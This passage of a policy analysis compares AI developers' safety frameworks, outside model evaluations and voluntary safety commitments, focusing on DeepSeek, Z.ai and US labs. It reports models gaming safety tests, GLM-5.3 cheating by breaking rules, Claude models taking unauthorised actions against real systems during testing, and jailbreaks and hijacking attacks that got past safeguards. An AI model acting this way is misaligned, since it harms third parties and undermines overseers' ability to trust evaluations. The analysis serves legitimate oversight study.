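| L1 | Below the strongest open model | The standard safety evaluation |
| L2 | At or above the strongest open model, but below the leading closed models | A red-line analysis, strict safeguards, tests without service-side filters, consideration of a phased release, and the ethics committee's approval |
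| L3 | At or above the leading closed models | A red-line analysis showing a documented safety margin, and the ethics committee's approval |

A red line is a level of danger that DeepSeek considers unacceptable. The safety margin is the distance between that line and the risk that remains after safeguards. DeepSeek sets no numerical limits and relies on expert judgement, according to ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026). DeepSeek also doesn't promise to publish the full analysis. For L3 models, where the danger is greatest, outsiders may learn only that DeepSeek considered the margin sufficient.

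The ethics committee has at least seven members, including a chair and two vice-chairs, from management and from the safety, legal, policy, model, product and operations teams. It can invite outside experts when necessary. On paper it has more power than OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, whose recommendations the leadership can reject. But the committee includes managers and product staff with an interest in releasing models, so its independence may be limited in practice. DeepSeek does require the teams that evaluate safety to be separate from those that manage releases.

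DeepSeek says it will not release a model of any tier if the remaining risk is unacceptable. Its options include pausing, choosing a different version of the model and removing the dangerous capability, according to 凤凰网科技's *DeepSeek披露AI系统性风险管理政策，设模型开源红线* (2026). For L2 models, DeepSeek prioritizes safeguards that still work after people download the model.

Some of DeepSeek's measures for open models will do little. 程 reports that DeepSeek's licences and terms of use will cover the dangers the policy identifies. But the company mostly uses the MIT licence, which doesn't restrict how people use the software, and someone planning a biological attack would ignore the terms anyway. DeepSeek will also watch for public reports of problems after release, but it won't be able to recall the model.

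DeepSeek's promise to publish is stronger. It says it will release a model card with every general-purpose model, and a technical report where appropriate. These documents will name the risks it assessed, summarise the results of internal and outside evaluations, and explain why it approved the release. If DeepSeek keeps this promise and the summaries contain specific findings, its new releases should all count as having results at launch under SemiAnalysis' rule, unlike R1 and the V4 family.

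### Taking one model through the tiers

Suppose Fernway, the invented company, adopts DeepSeek's policy and wants to publish the weights of Larch. It tests the model without service-side filters and gets these results:

| Risk | Invented test | Larch | Strongest open model | Leading closed model | Tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattack | Practice computers broken into, out of 20 | 4 | 3 | 12 | L2 |
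| Chemical and biological | Laboratory problems solved, out of 50 | 18 | 22 | 35 | L1 |
| Harmful manipulation | Volunteers persuaded of a false claim, out of 100 | 30 | 34 | 41 | L1 |
| Loss of control | Monitoring checks evaded, out of 40 | 9 | 10 | 21 | L1 |

Larch is weaker than the strongest open model in three of the four areas, but its cyber score puts it in L2. DeepSeek ignores overall rankings because a model that is mediocre on average can still be exceptionally good at something dangerous.

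Fernway may be able to offer Larch online almost immediately, with filters and account bans to limit hacking. To publish the weights, it has to analyse how close Larch is to the cyber red line, consider releasing it in phases, and get the committee's approval. It could also remove hacking data from the training material, as Moonshot did. If the retrained model broke into only two computers, it would drop to L1.

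Suppose Fernway's next model breaks into 13 of the 20 computers, which makes it L3. Fernway has set its red line at breaking into networks as well defended as a power company's. The model fails in all ten attempts on a practice version of such a network. That result is still consistent with a true success rate of up to about 26%, at the 95% confidence level, and an attacker could keep trying. The committee would have to decide whether ten attempts were enough, and DeepSeek's policy doesn't set a minimum number.

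### What happens when rivals improve

Larch's tier could change without any change to Larch. If a competitor published a model that broke into nine of the 20 computers, Larch, with a score of four, would fall from L2 to L1, and Fernway could release the weights under its standard procedure. Similarly, if the best closed model improved from 12 computers to 18, Fernway's next model, with a score of 13, would move from L3 to L2 and no longer need a documented safety margin.

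A model's level could fall quickly when a stronger open model is released. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 81% on a hacking test, compared with 33% for its predecessor. Suppose these were the strongest open models for hacking before and after Moonshot published K3.1 Pro's weights on 4 November 2026. A DeepSeek model that scored 60% would have been at least L2 on 3 November but L1 on 5 November, even though it would have been just as useful to a criminal.

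The case for moving tiers is that they measure how much danger a release adds. If everyone can already download a better hacking model, withholding a weaker one deprives honest users of it and barely hinders attackers. Comparing two models is also easier than judging how dangerous one is in absolute terms. A company with few biologists may not be able to make that judgement, but it can probably find out whether its model outperforms another.

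I would be the wrong approach to treat the strongest open model as safe, however.

If a company releases a model it should have held back, this system lowers the requirements for every company that follows. Ten similar models can also pose more risk than one, because they give attackers more options and make any single safeguard less useful. DeepSeek partly accounts for this by requiring its evaluators to record a model's cumulative contribution to a risk as well as its marginal one.

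If two companies with DeepSeek's policy took turns releasing models slightly stronger than each other's, each release would go through L2 and then become the standard for the next one. Only the red-line analysis would ever stop this gradual escalation, so it matters a great deal that DeepSeek has published no numbers for the red lines.

US companies generally keep the risk threshold fixed but leave themselves room to respond less strictly, while in DeepSeek's policy the threshold itself moves. OpenAI's biological threshold is still measured against the tools of 2021, but its 2025 Preparedness Framework lets the company adjust its safeguards if a rival releases a high-risk model without comparable protection. Anthropic's promise to delay depends on whether it is ahead of its competitors.

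DeepSeek may also have trouble measuring the closed models, because their safeguards block many dangerous requests and only vetted users can get versions such as Mythos. If a closed model refuses to attack a practice network, it will look less capable than it is, and DeepSeek's own model will seem closer to L3. That error is at least on the cautious side. DeepSeek could avoid it by using the scores in American system cards, so better disclosure by US labs would help a Chinese lab classify its models correctly.

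### The Shanghai framework and the other Chinese developers

DeepSeek takes its red-line categories from version 2.0 of the Frontier AI Risk Management Framework, according to ChinaTechNews. Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research institute that also makes models, wrote the framework with Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation that works on AI safety. They published the first version in July 2025 as a guide for developers in general.

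In that version, a red line marks an intolerable outcome, and a yellow line is an early warning that a model may be approaching one. A model below the yellow line is in the green zone, and its developer can release it with ordinary precautions. In the yellow zone, the developer needs stronger safeguards and tighter control over who can use the model. In the red zone, the developer should stop deployment and, if necessary, development.

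Under the framework, evaluators should also consider where people will use a model and who might misuse it, along with what it can do. The same hacking ability is more dangerous in an agent connected to a company's network than in a chatbot with no tools. The laboratory first tested leading models against these thresholds in 2025 and found none over a red line, though some were in the yellow zone.

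DeepSeek seems to have kept the red lines but replaced the yellow ones with comparisons to rival models. That makes the policy easier to apply, but DeepSeek's threshold could rise when a competitor releases a more dangerous model, whereas the original yellow lines would stay fixed. Concordia helped write the standard that DeepSeek uses, and it also evaluated a DeepSeek model in November 2026 at the company's request.

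None of the other eight Chinese developers appears to have published a framework. In November 2025 the Future of Life Institute found none from Z.ai or Alibaba, or from DeepSeek at that time. Z.ai had promised in an international pledge to write one. China's official AI Safety Governance Framework is general guidance and doesn't commit a company to particular release decisions.

Companies without a public framework can still act cautiously, as Moonshot and MiniMax did. But MiniMax hasn't said which test results would lead it to keep M4's weights private, so outsiders have no standard for judging its eventual decision.

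### The four main frameworks compared

| Company | What triggers action | Who decides | Outside checks | What it promises to publish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Capability thresholds such as CB-1 and CB-2; a delay only under narrow conditions | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer, with review by the board and trust | Outside review of some Risk Reports | Risk Reports every three to six months |
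| OpenAI | High and Critical ratings; separate alignment standards | Leadership, advised by the Safety Advisory Group and overseen by a board committee | Outside tests of the most capable models; four organisations assess its work from inside the company, as described in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* | Assessment details in a system card or similar document at launch |
| Google DeepMind | Critical Capability Levels and early signs of reaching them | Internal governance bodies; unclear who can overrule executives | Some outside testing; the Future of Life Institute has called for an independent audit | Only limited promises, though it publishes reports on flagships |
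| DeepSeek | Comparison with the strongest open and closed models, plus red lines | Ethics committee for L2 and L3 open weights | Outside experts when the committee invites them | A model card with every general-purpose model, including a summary of results and reasons for release |

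## Tests and reviews by outsiders

Outsiders can test a Chinese model themselves once its weights are online, so they know a fair amount about what a few Chinese flagship models can do, but very little about how their developers manage the risks. The strongest US models are closed, and outsiders need the company's permission to use a version without safeguards or read internal records. In the US, some evaluators can also check whether a company's own risk assessment is sound.

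### CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.2

Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026 without reporting results on cyber capabilities, agent security or safeguards. CAISI, the US government's testing centre, tested all three. It downloaded the weights, ran the model on its own servers and compared it with US and Chinese rivals (*Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2*, 2026).

CAISI measured hacking ability with two main benchmarks. ExploitBench gives a model 41 known flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser, and scores how far the model gets towards a working attack. CTF-Archive is a set of difficult hacking puzzles. CAISI switched off the US companies' service-side safeguards for these tests, so that they wouldn't hide what the models could do.

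| Model | ExploitBench | CTF-Archive |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 21.4% | 39.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 38.1% | 48.4% |
| GPT-5.5 | 40.7% | 70.5% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 57.2% | 65.6% |

Overall, GLM-5.2 was about as good at hacking as Claude Opus 4.6, which came out in February. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) similarly put GLM-5.2 four to seven months behind closed models. CAISI also tested Moonshot's Kimi K3, which scored 32% on ExploitBench, about one and a half times GLM-5.2's score.

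To test GLM-5.2's safeguards, CAISI wrote 30 cyber requests with an openly malicious purpose, such as sabotage. The model refused most of them, even when CAISI used the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks. But it never refused when CAISI asked it to build exploits step by step in ten ExploitBench tasks without mentioning a malicious purpose, which a competent criminal would also leave out. If Z.ai had published only the refusal rate for the 30 requests, GLM-5.2 would have counted as having a safety result under SemiAnalysis' rule, but it would have seemed much safer to readers than it is.

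GLM-5.2 answered fewer sensitive biology questions than the other Chinese models CAISI tested, but far more than the US models. CAISI measured whether each model answered and in how much detail, but did not check whether the answers were correct, so the results do not show whether GLM-5.2's answers would have been useful.

Z.ai would have had favorable results to report on agent security. CAISI tried 31 public hijacking attacks on GLM-5.2, and none got the model to carry out an attacker's instructions. When CAISI used an automated system to develop new attacks, GLM-5.2 resisted them for longer than other open-weight models did, but not as long as the closed US models.

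These comparisons favour the US companies in one respect, because CAISI ran the safeguard and security tests on the US models with their service-side filters on and on the Chinese models without any, as a person who downloaded them would. This setup is right for measuring what an attacker can get, but it makes it hard to judge which company trained its model more carefully. Z.ai's own service may also block requests that the downloaded model answers. However, CAISI didn't remove GLM-5.2's refusals by further training, as a determined attacker could.

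CAISI belongs to the Commerce Department, which also enforces export controls against China, and the US government would like foreign companies to choose American models. Its results therefore call for some caution, especially those from the safeguard tests, whose questions are private. But CAISI published both favorable and unfavorable results for GLM-5.2, and it reproduced two of Z.ai's own scores, in science and mathematics. Z.ai had placed the model between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 in programming, but on a private software test that CAISI wrote, GLM-5.2 did significantly worse than even Opus 4.6.

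### Outside tests of GLM-5.3

Z.ai initially held back the weights of its next flagship, GLM-5.3, and gave access to selected partners. Baptista and Chen of Reuters reported that Z.ai had added systems to screen risky requests and monitor the model's work, and had trained it to reject malicious tasks. Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI, a Beijing safety consultancy, said that as far as he knew, no Chinese lab had previously given safety as a public reason for delaying the release of weights.

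GLM-5.3's weights went online after a short delay, and by early October they had been available for more than a month without Z.ai's screening or monitoring. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), a study published by Anthropic, found that simple techniques got past the model's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated tests. The same techniques never worked against Claude models with their safeguards on.

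Anthropic had considered Claude Mythos Preview so good at hacking that in April it gave access only to selected defenders. Within months, GLM-5.3 nearly matched it. GLM-5.3 hijacked a program's control flow, which lets an attacker choose what the program does next, in 4% of trials, and Mythos Preview did so in 6%. Blanco (2026) reports in *GLM-5.3* that, in the same study, GLM-5.3 built exploits in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56. With so few successes, a difference of six could easily be due to chance.

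Anthropic competes with Z.ai, keeps its own models closed and supports export controls on China, so a study showing that a free Chinese model is dangerous helps both its business and its political case. Its comparison of safeguards deserves particular scepticism, since Anthropic designed the test and its models got a perfect score.

The findings on hacking ability are more secure because other evaluators found much the same thing:

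- CAISI had already called GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model on 17 September.
- The security firm Irregular found that GLM-5.3 completed 3 of 13 multi-stage attacks at least once, the best result it had recorded for an openly available model, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). It still trailed the leading closed models.
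- Japan's AI Safety Institute found that GLM-5.3 was more than twice as good as its predecessor at developing attack code, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026).

Irregular has worked for leading US labs, so it isn't neutral either. The Japanese institute is part of a government agency and has no competing model to sell. All four are unlikely to have exaggerated in the same direction.

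In separate tests, Irregular also found that GLM-5.3 repeatedly ignored instructions. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the model got some correct answers by breaking the rules. Such behaviour would be a nuisance in a chatbot but could be much worse in an agent with access to a company's network.

Blanco cites the AI researcher Nathan Lambert, who pointed out that by 6 October nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to GLM-5.3. Lambert thinks this weakens the case for banning open models. It is some evidence that GLM-5.3 isn't doing much harm, but attackers rarely reveal which model they used, and investigators can take months to work out what happened.

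The main weakness of this outside testing is its narrow range. Several evaluators measured GLM-5.3's hacking ability within about six weeks, but none of these studies measured how much it could help someone make a biological weapon. Z.ai could have filled that gap more easily than anyone else. Evaluators also concentrate on a few flagship models, so their tests provide almost no information about the hundreds of smaller Chinese models for which SemiAnalysis found no safety disclosure.

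### Evaluators in China

CAICT, a Chinese government research institute, has tested models for safety since 2024. It belongs to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, which is responsible for helping the industry grow. Companies take part voluntarily. In 2026 they could register for a round of tests in June and July and receive certificates afterwards, according to ChinAI.

CAICT has given Chinese models unfavorable ratings. In July 2025 it evaluated 15 programming models (nine from Alibaba, four from Z.ai and two from DeepSeek) and rated 11 of them medium-risk or worse, including two high-risk. It rated three others low-risk and put one in its safest category, "controllable risk".

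The larger problem is that CAICT usually withholds models' names. For example, it reported that one Chinese reasoning model released in 2025 produced harmful output three times as often when testers used manipulative prompts. A company that had built a product on that model would want to know its name. Anonymity probably persuades more developers to take part, but it also removes most of the pressure on them to improve.

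ChinAI's *Abandoned?* found in 2025 that CAICT was publishing results from its safety benchmark every quarter, while two other Chinese safety benchmarks had gone well over a year without an update. One was from the benchmarking group SuperCLUE, and the other was from Shanghai AI Laboratory and Fudan University.

Concordia AI monitors frontier models from China and abroad for cyber, biological, chemical and loss-of-control risks. Its approach is more useful because it scores their capabilities separately from their safeguards. A single safety score could rank a weak model with no safeguards the same as a powerful one with good safeguards. Concordia has reasons to stay on good terms with Chinese developers such as DeepSeek, which asked it to test a model.

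### Access to US labs

US labs give some outside evaluators far more information than they publish, but the terms vary widely. The table also includes CAISI's test of GLM-5.2 for comparison.

| Evaluator and subject | What the evaluator could see | What the company could do before publication |
|---|---|---|
| METR, Anthropic's misalignment assessment, October 2026 | Anthropic's internal Risk Report | Veto the review or redact any part |
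| METR, AI research at Anthropic, November 2026 | The private Risk Report and extensive other non-public data | Redact non-public information, though METR could disclose that it had |
| METR's six staff inside Anthropic | Access similar to an employee's | Require narrow redactions, with no veto |
| Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire at OpenAI | Information within each group's agreed scope | Redact confidential information and request delays |
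| CAISI, GLM-5.2 | The public weights | Nothing |

Anthropic gives six METR staff company equipment, a place to work and access to internal tools, under an arrangement it announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, emphasises that Anthropic cannot block their reports. Anthropic's other evaluators, including SecureBio and Accenture, have less access and more limited rights to publish.

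OpenAI announced agreements with its four embedded assessors about a month later. Having four groups makes OpenAI less dependent on any one group's judgement, and Goodfire and Transluce specialise in examining what happens inside models. But each group sees only what its agreement covers, so a problem that none of the agreements covers could go unnoticed. OpenAI can also request delays, and because it releases a new flagship every couple of months, a late report may describe a model that customers have stopped using.

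Even so, none of the nine Chinese developers appears to have given outsiders comparable access. Outsiders have tested GLM-5.3 extensively but have not learned how Z.ai monitors its own use of the model or what incidents it has had.

*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that it is not, because METR has too few staff, is too close to Anthropic, and depends on access that Anthropic can withdraw at any time. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies and that it works in a research centre that also hosts some lab staff. Gyges is right that such ties would disqualify a financial auditor. Anthropic's ability to withdraw access is a more serious problem, since a bank can't dismiss its government examiners after a bad report.

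Irene Solaiman, the policy chief at Hugging Face, said that evaluators need expertise and repeatable tests in addition to access, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Other researchers can repeat many of CAISI's tests of GLM-5.2 because the weights are public, but they can't repeat METR's review of confidential records.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic

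METR's most revealing review covers the misalignment section of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026). Anthropic argued that its models probably lacked strong covert abilities and that the misalignment it knew about was unlikely to do much harm. It thought it very unlikely that a model had severe, undetected misalignment that affected its behaviour in every situation. It also expected monitoring and other safeguards to prevent most of the catastrophic harm that misalignment might otherwise cause. Anthropic concluded that the risk from its models as of July 2026 was low.

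In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (October 2026), Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes agreed that the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models weren't yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They gave much less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

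This is a weak endorsement because, if limited capability keeps the risk low, the risk will rise as models improve. Anthropic has released two new pairs of flagship models since July. A company that relies on its own safety assessment to decide when to slow down needs methods that would detect greater danger.

Jurkovic and colleagues had also seen examples that Anthropic left out of the public report, which led them to think that its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. So a careful outside reader of one of the most detailed risk reports in the industry would have formed too favourable a view of the monitoring. To its credit, Anthropic did not use its power to veto the review, and it redacted nothing.

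Two more reviews followed on 5 November, covering the risk that AI could speed up AI research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. In May, METR (2026) had found that the corresponding section of Anthropic's February report didn't adequately support its conclusion.

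The second of the November reviews, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), shows the limits of the right to publish. METR was free to share its highest-level conclusions, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove information that could help other developers move faster. That is reasonable, particularly for a company worried about a race, but readers have to trust METR's judgement on evidence that METR itself was unsure how to interpret. Redactions had mattered much less in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot study with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR said the companies had removed nothing important to its conclusions, except where the report noted otherwise.

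In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that it is too early to rely on auditors. An accountant can check a company's books against agreed rules, but there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control. Evaluators with secret evidence would have to rely on their own opinions, and other researchers couldn't correct them or develop better standards. This is a strong argument for publishing more of the evidence, but a weaker one against embedded evaluators, since somebody should examine the information that labs have good reasons to keep secret.

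Outside review can also uncover problems before the evaluators have read anything. Anthropic disclosed in July that its models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems in three incidents, which it had found by scanning about 141,000 transcripts. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the scan had missed a set of transcripts. The company noticed them in August while assembling material METR had requested. They contained a fourth incident, from January, which might otherwise have stayed hidden for much longer. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other incidents as severe.

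### When models recognise a test

Chinese models have also started to recognise when they are being tested, as GPT-6.2 Astra sometimes does. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* (Chow, 2026) describes a June study by Neo Research, an evaluation lab in Singapore. The lab gave models from DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai a test that Anthropic developed, in which a fictional scenario threatens a model's goals or continued operation. DeepSeek's V4 Pro wrote in its reasoning that the scenario was probably fictional.

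Within a few months, Chinese models went from almost never recognising the test to recognising it nearly as often as US models. Claude Opus 4.5 recognised it almost 80% of the time. Neo Research attributed the increase mainly to the models' greater general ability, so newer models are likely to be even harder to test this way.

This makes refusal rates and alignment scores less reliable in both countries, but a model can't fake a working exploit. GLM-5.3 is at least as capable at hacking as its scores indicate, so the evidence that Chinese open models are dangerous is stronger than the evidence that any US model is well behaved.

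In July, AISI asked Claude Mythos 5 to find a protected piece of data in a simulated network, with internet access on and cyber safeguards off. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs, the model took unauthorised actions that affected real people or organisations. In one case, it submitted malicious code to a real software project. AISI later replayed that scenario and found that telling the model its target was real didn't make it attack less often. Newer Claude models attacked less often but also stated more often that they were being tested, so it is unclear how much their behaviour in real use has improved.

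### Do labs that disclose more have safer models?

The companies that publish the most had stronger safeguards when CAISI tested US and Chinese models together. Models from OpenAI and Anthropic answered fewer sensitive biology questions than GLM-5.2 and resisted newly developed hijacking attacks for longer. CAISI found a much larger gap when it evaluated DeepSeek in September 2025. Agents built on DeepSeek's May 2025 update of R1 were 12 times as likely as US models to follow malicious instructions. Under a common jailbreak, the R1 update complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the US models.

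In the same month, DeepSeek published its own safety results in Nature, describing the original R1 as moderately safe. The two studies tested different versions of the model with different questions, so neither disproves the other. Still, CAISI's findings were much worse than DeepSeek's paper suggested.

But these tests don't show that disclosure makes models safer. Richer companies can afford both better safeguards and longer system cards, and the US models had service-side filters. The US models were also much better at hacking, so they would do more damage if somebody stole the weights or defeated the safeguards. Whether they count as safer depends on how much one trusts those protections.

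Differences among the Chinese companies' models are also hard to explain by how much each company disclosed. Z.ai published nothing about GLM-5.2's safeguards, yet the model did better than its Chinese rivals on both biology questions and hijacking. Z.ai published more about GLM-5.3, but attackers could bypass that model's safeguards most of the time.

A missing test result is only weak evidence that a model is unsafe. Z.ai reported nothing on agent security, yet GLM-5.2 turned out to be unusually good at resisting hijacking. Either Z.ai hadn't run such a test, or it had and didn't think the result worth publishing.

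## Voluntary commitments the Chinese companies signed

Z.ai, then called Zhipu, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, two years before it released GLM-5.2. The commitments included public promises about openness. Zhipu was the only Chinese company among the 16 original signatories, according to the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024). The seven main US developers also signed.

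MiniMax followed on 7 February 2025, three days before the next summit opened in Paris. MLex (2025), a news service that covers regulation, reported that it joined on the same day as the US companies Nvidia and Magic and the Chinese start-up 01.AI, which SemiAnalysis didn't count. The UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) records new signatories on that date and none since.

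Many more of the nine developers signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments, a pledge that China's AI Industry Alliance launched in December 2024. CAICT, the government research institute that also tests models, runs the alliance's secretariat. AGORA's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments (China AI Industry Alliance)* (2024), an entry in a database of AI policy documents, lists 17 initial signatories. Seven of them are among the developers SemiAnalysis counted.

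| Developer | Seoul commitments | Chinese industry commitments | EU code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | No | Yes | No known signature |
| ByteDance | No | Yes, through its cloud business, Volcano Engine | No known signature |
| Tencent | No | Yes | No known signature |
| Baidu | No | Yes | No known signature |
| DeepSeek | No | Yes | No known signature |
| Z.ai | Yes, May 2024 | Yes | No known signature |
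| Moonshot | No | Not among the first signatories | No known signature |
| MiniMax | Yes, February 2025 | Yes | No known signature |
| StepFun | No | Not among the first signatories | No known signature |

Moonshot and StepFun may have joined the Chinese pledge later. The list of signatories is easy to misread because it uses legal names, such as Shanghai Xiyu for MiniMax, and because DeepSeek appears as "DeepQuest" in the English translation.

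### What companies promised in Seoul

AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) has the full text. Each company promised to:

1. Assess the risks of its frontier models before release and, where appropriate, before and during training.
2. Set thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable without further safeguards, explain how it chose them, and give examples.
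3. Explain how it will choose safeguards and use them to keep risks below those thresholds.
4. Decide in advance what to do if a model reaches a threshold. If no safeguards could reduce the risk enough, the company would not develop or release the model at all.
5. Publish a safety framework by the Paris summit of February 2025.
6. Report publicly on how it is carrying out these promises, and explain what part outsiders play in assessing its models.

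Fernway, the invented company, had a framework that restricted any model that could break into more than half of its practice computers. Under the Seoul commitments, it would also have to explain why it chose half and say what it would do if even a monitored service wasn't safe enough.

The commitments don't require a company to publish test results for each model or to publish anything on launch day. But it's hard to see how a company could report publicly on its risk assessments without giving some results. The signatories also affirmed that they would publicly report their models' capabilities and limitations.

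A large exception lets a company withhold information if publishing it would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets "to a degree disproportionate to the societal benefit". The company should then share the details with trusted bodies, such as its own government. Each company decides when the exception applies, so Z.ai could argue that it met this promise by showing its results to Chinese officials.

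The commitments apply only to frontier models, defined as those that match or exceed the most advanced ones. GLM-5.2 was several months behind the best closed models, so Z.ai could also claim that its promises have never applied to anything it has released. I don't think this excuses Z.ai from the framework requirement, because the February 2025 deadline applied to every signatory. It would also make the signature meaningless. Peng Zhang, Zhipu's chief executive, called robust safety measures "imperative" in a statement that the UK government published with the commitments.

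### Who published a framework

The main US developers mostly kept this promise. Anthropic and OpenAI published frameworks in 2023, and Google DeepMind did so days before the Seoul summit. Meta, Microsoft and Amazon published theirs in February 2025. xAI had only a draft by the Paris summit and didn't replace it until August 2025.

Z.ai has not published the framework it committed to, although the record is confusing. In November 2025 the Future of Life Institute (2025) listed the framework as published, with implementation in progress. The next month the institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) urged Z.ai to make its full framework public. By July 2026 the institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) stated that Z.ai had not published one. Most likely, Z.ai has some internal policy that it described to the institute in a survey, and the institute's first entry overstated the framework's status. Z.ai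 is about 22 months past the deadline.

The institute's other entries also need care, because they seem to depend on which companies answered its survey. In 2025, when xAI answered but Meta didn't, the institute rated xAI's framework as substantially implemented and couldn't tell how far Meta had got. In 2026, when only Meta of the two answered, it rated Meta's framework as substantially implemented and moved xAI's back to "in progress". Checking whether a company follows its framework is much harder than checking whether the framework exists.

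MiniMax doesn't appear to have published a framework either. It signed only three days before the deadline, which would excuse a short delay but not one of 22 months. The Future of Life Institute found no published framework from France's Mistral, another original signatory, and ranked it last of nine companies for safety overall.

The US companies have a worse record on the promise not to develop or release a model whose risks they can't control. According to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), the institute's reviewers found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause development near dangerous thresholds. Some companies made their commitments depend on what competitors do.

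The Seoul commitments let companies change their approach if they publicly explain why, and Anthropic did explain its decision. But the commitments require a company to stop if no safeguard can bring a model's risks below the company's threshold, with no exception for close races. If a rival were slightly ahead, the specific promise to delay in Anthropic's current policy would not require it to stop. On this reading, Anthropic has kept its promise to publish a framework but weakened the most important commitment the framework was supposed to contain. Z.ai never published such a commitment.

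Google was also accused of late disclosure in August 2025, when 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter arguing that it had broken the Seoul commitments by releasing Gemini 2.5 Pro without timely, detailed safety information. Google said it was honouring its commitments. The parliamentarians read the text more strictly than its wording requires, but their complaint was reasonable, since information about a model's risks is most useful before people start relying on it. Z.ai's GLM-5.2 would fail the same standard more badly, because Google did eventually publish a detailed model card.

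### The Chinese industry commitments

The Chinese pledge is broader on testing. Companies agreed to have red teams, specialists who attack a model to find its weaknesses, test models before every "release or update". That includes small models and dated snapshots, so the pledge covers roughly the same kinds of releases that SemiAnalysis counted. Seven of the nine developers therefore promised to test nearly everything they release, including many models that a US lab might reasonably consider too minor for a system card.

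But the tests don't have to cover the worst dangers. For large models, companies promised to focus on general understanding, reasoning and decision-making, and on performance in fields such as healthcare, finance and law. Testing whether a model gives reliable medical answers doesn't show whether it can help someone make a nerve agent. The text doesn't mention biological weapons or cyberattacks by people misusing a model.

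On transparency, the companies promised to disclose their safety governance measures and give clear information about each model's capabilities, suitable uses and limitations. They also promised to tell the public about potential risks through "model documentation, service agreements, or others". A warning in the terms of service that the model may produce harmful content could arguably satisfy this second promise, and no company promised to publish a refusal rate or any other test result.

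Carnegie Endowment (2025) saw "distinctive similarities" between the Chinese and Seoul commitments and hoped they might lead companies in different countries towards shared practices. The similarities are real for organisation and general openness, and two more Chinese companies did join the Seoul commitments weeks later. The differences matter more for disclosure:

| Subject | Seoul commitments | Chinese industry commitments, December 2024 |
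|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Those at or above the level of the most advanced | AI models generally, before each release or update |
| Main concern of testing | Severe risks | Safety and reliability, with priority on general abilities and important industries |
| Safety framework | Publish one, with thresholds for intolerable risk | Set risk baselines and disclose governance measures |
| Information about a model | Capabilities, limitations, and suitable and unsuitable uses | Capabilities, limitations, suitable fields and potential risks |
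| Test results for each model | No explicit duty to publish | No duty to publish |
| Grounds for withholding information | Greater risk or commercial secrets | None stated |
| Promise to hold back a model | Yes, if safeguards can't keep risks below the thresholds | No |

CAICT and several other Chinese institutions presented a revised version at the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2025. Secrss (2025), a Chinese security news site, reprinted it in full. The revision adds a commitment on international cooperation. Companies also agree to assess how people might misuse AI in "frontier fields" and to prevent misuse in high-risk situations. These changes bring it somewhat closer to the Seoul commitments.

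The revision also drops the 2024 wording in which companies agreed to study risks such as "uncontrollable elements" in AI agents and robots. The promises on testing and transparency are almost unchanged. CAICT published the new version without a list of signatories, so it is unclear whether the seven developers have accepted it.

CAICT said it would help put the commitments into practice through disclosure and testing. In July 2025, DeepSeek and other large companies gave their own accounts of how they had carried out the original version. No one appears to have published an independent check on whether they kept their promises.

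CAICT's model tests can't fill this gap, because CAICT usually withholds the models' names. Even its poor ratings for programming models from Alibaba, Z.ai and DeepSeek don't prove that these signatories broke the commitments, because a company can test a model as promised, find that it is unsafe and release it anyway. Under the Seoul commitments, by contrast, a sufficiently bad result should stop the release.

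### The EU code and the New Delhi commitments

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI is a voluntary way for companies to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The European Commission's August 2025 list of first signatories included no Chinese companies. In 2025 the Future of Life Institute urged Z.ai, DeepSeek and Alibaba to consider signing. In its 2026 index, which used evidence up to early June, the institute found that none of the three had taken a public position.

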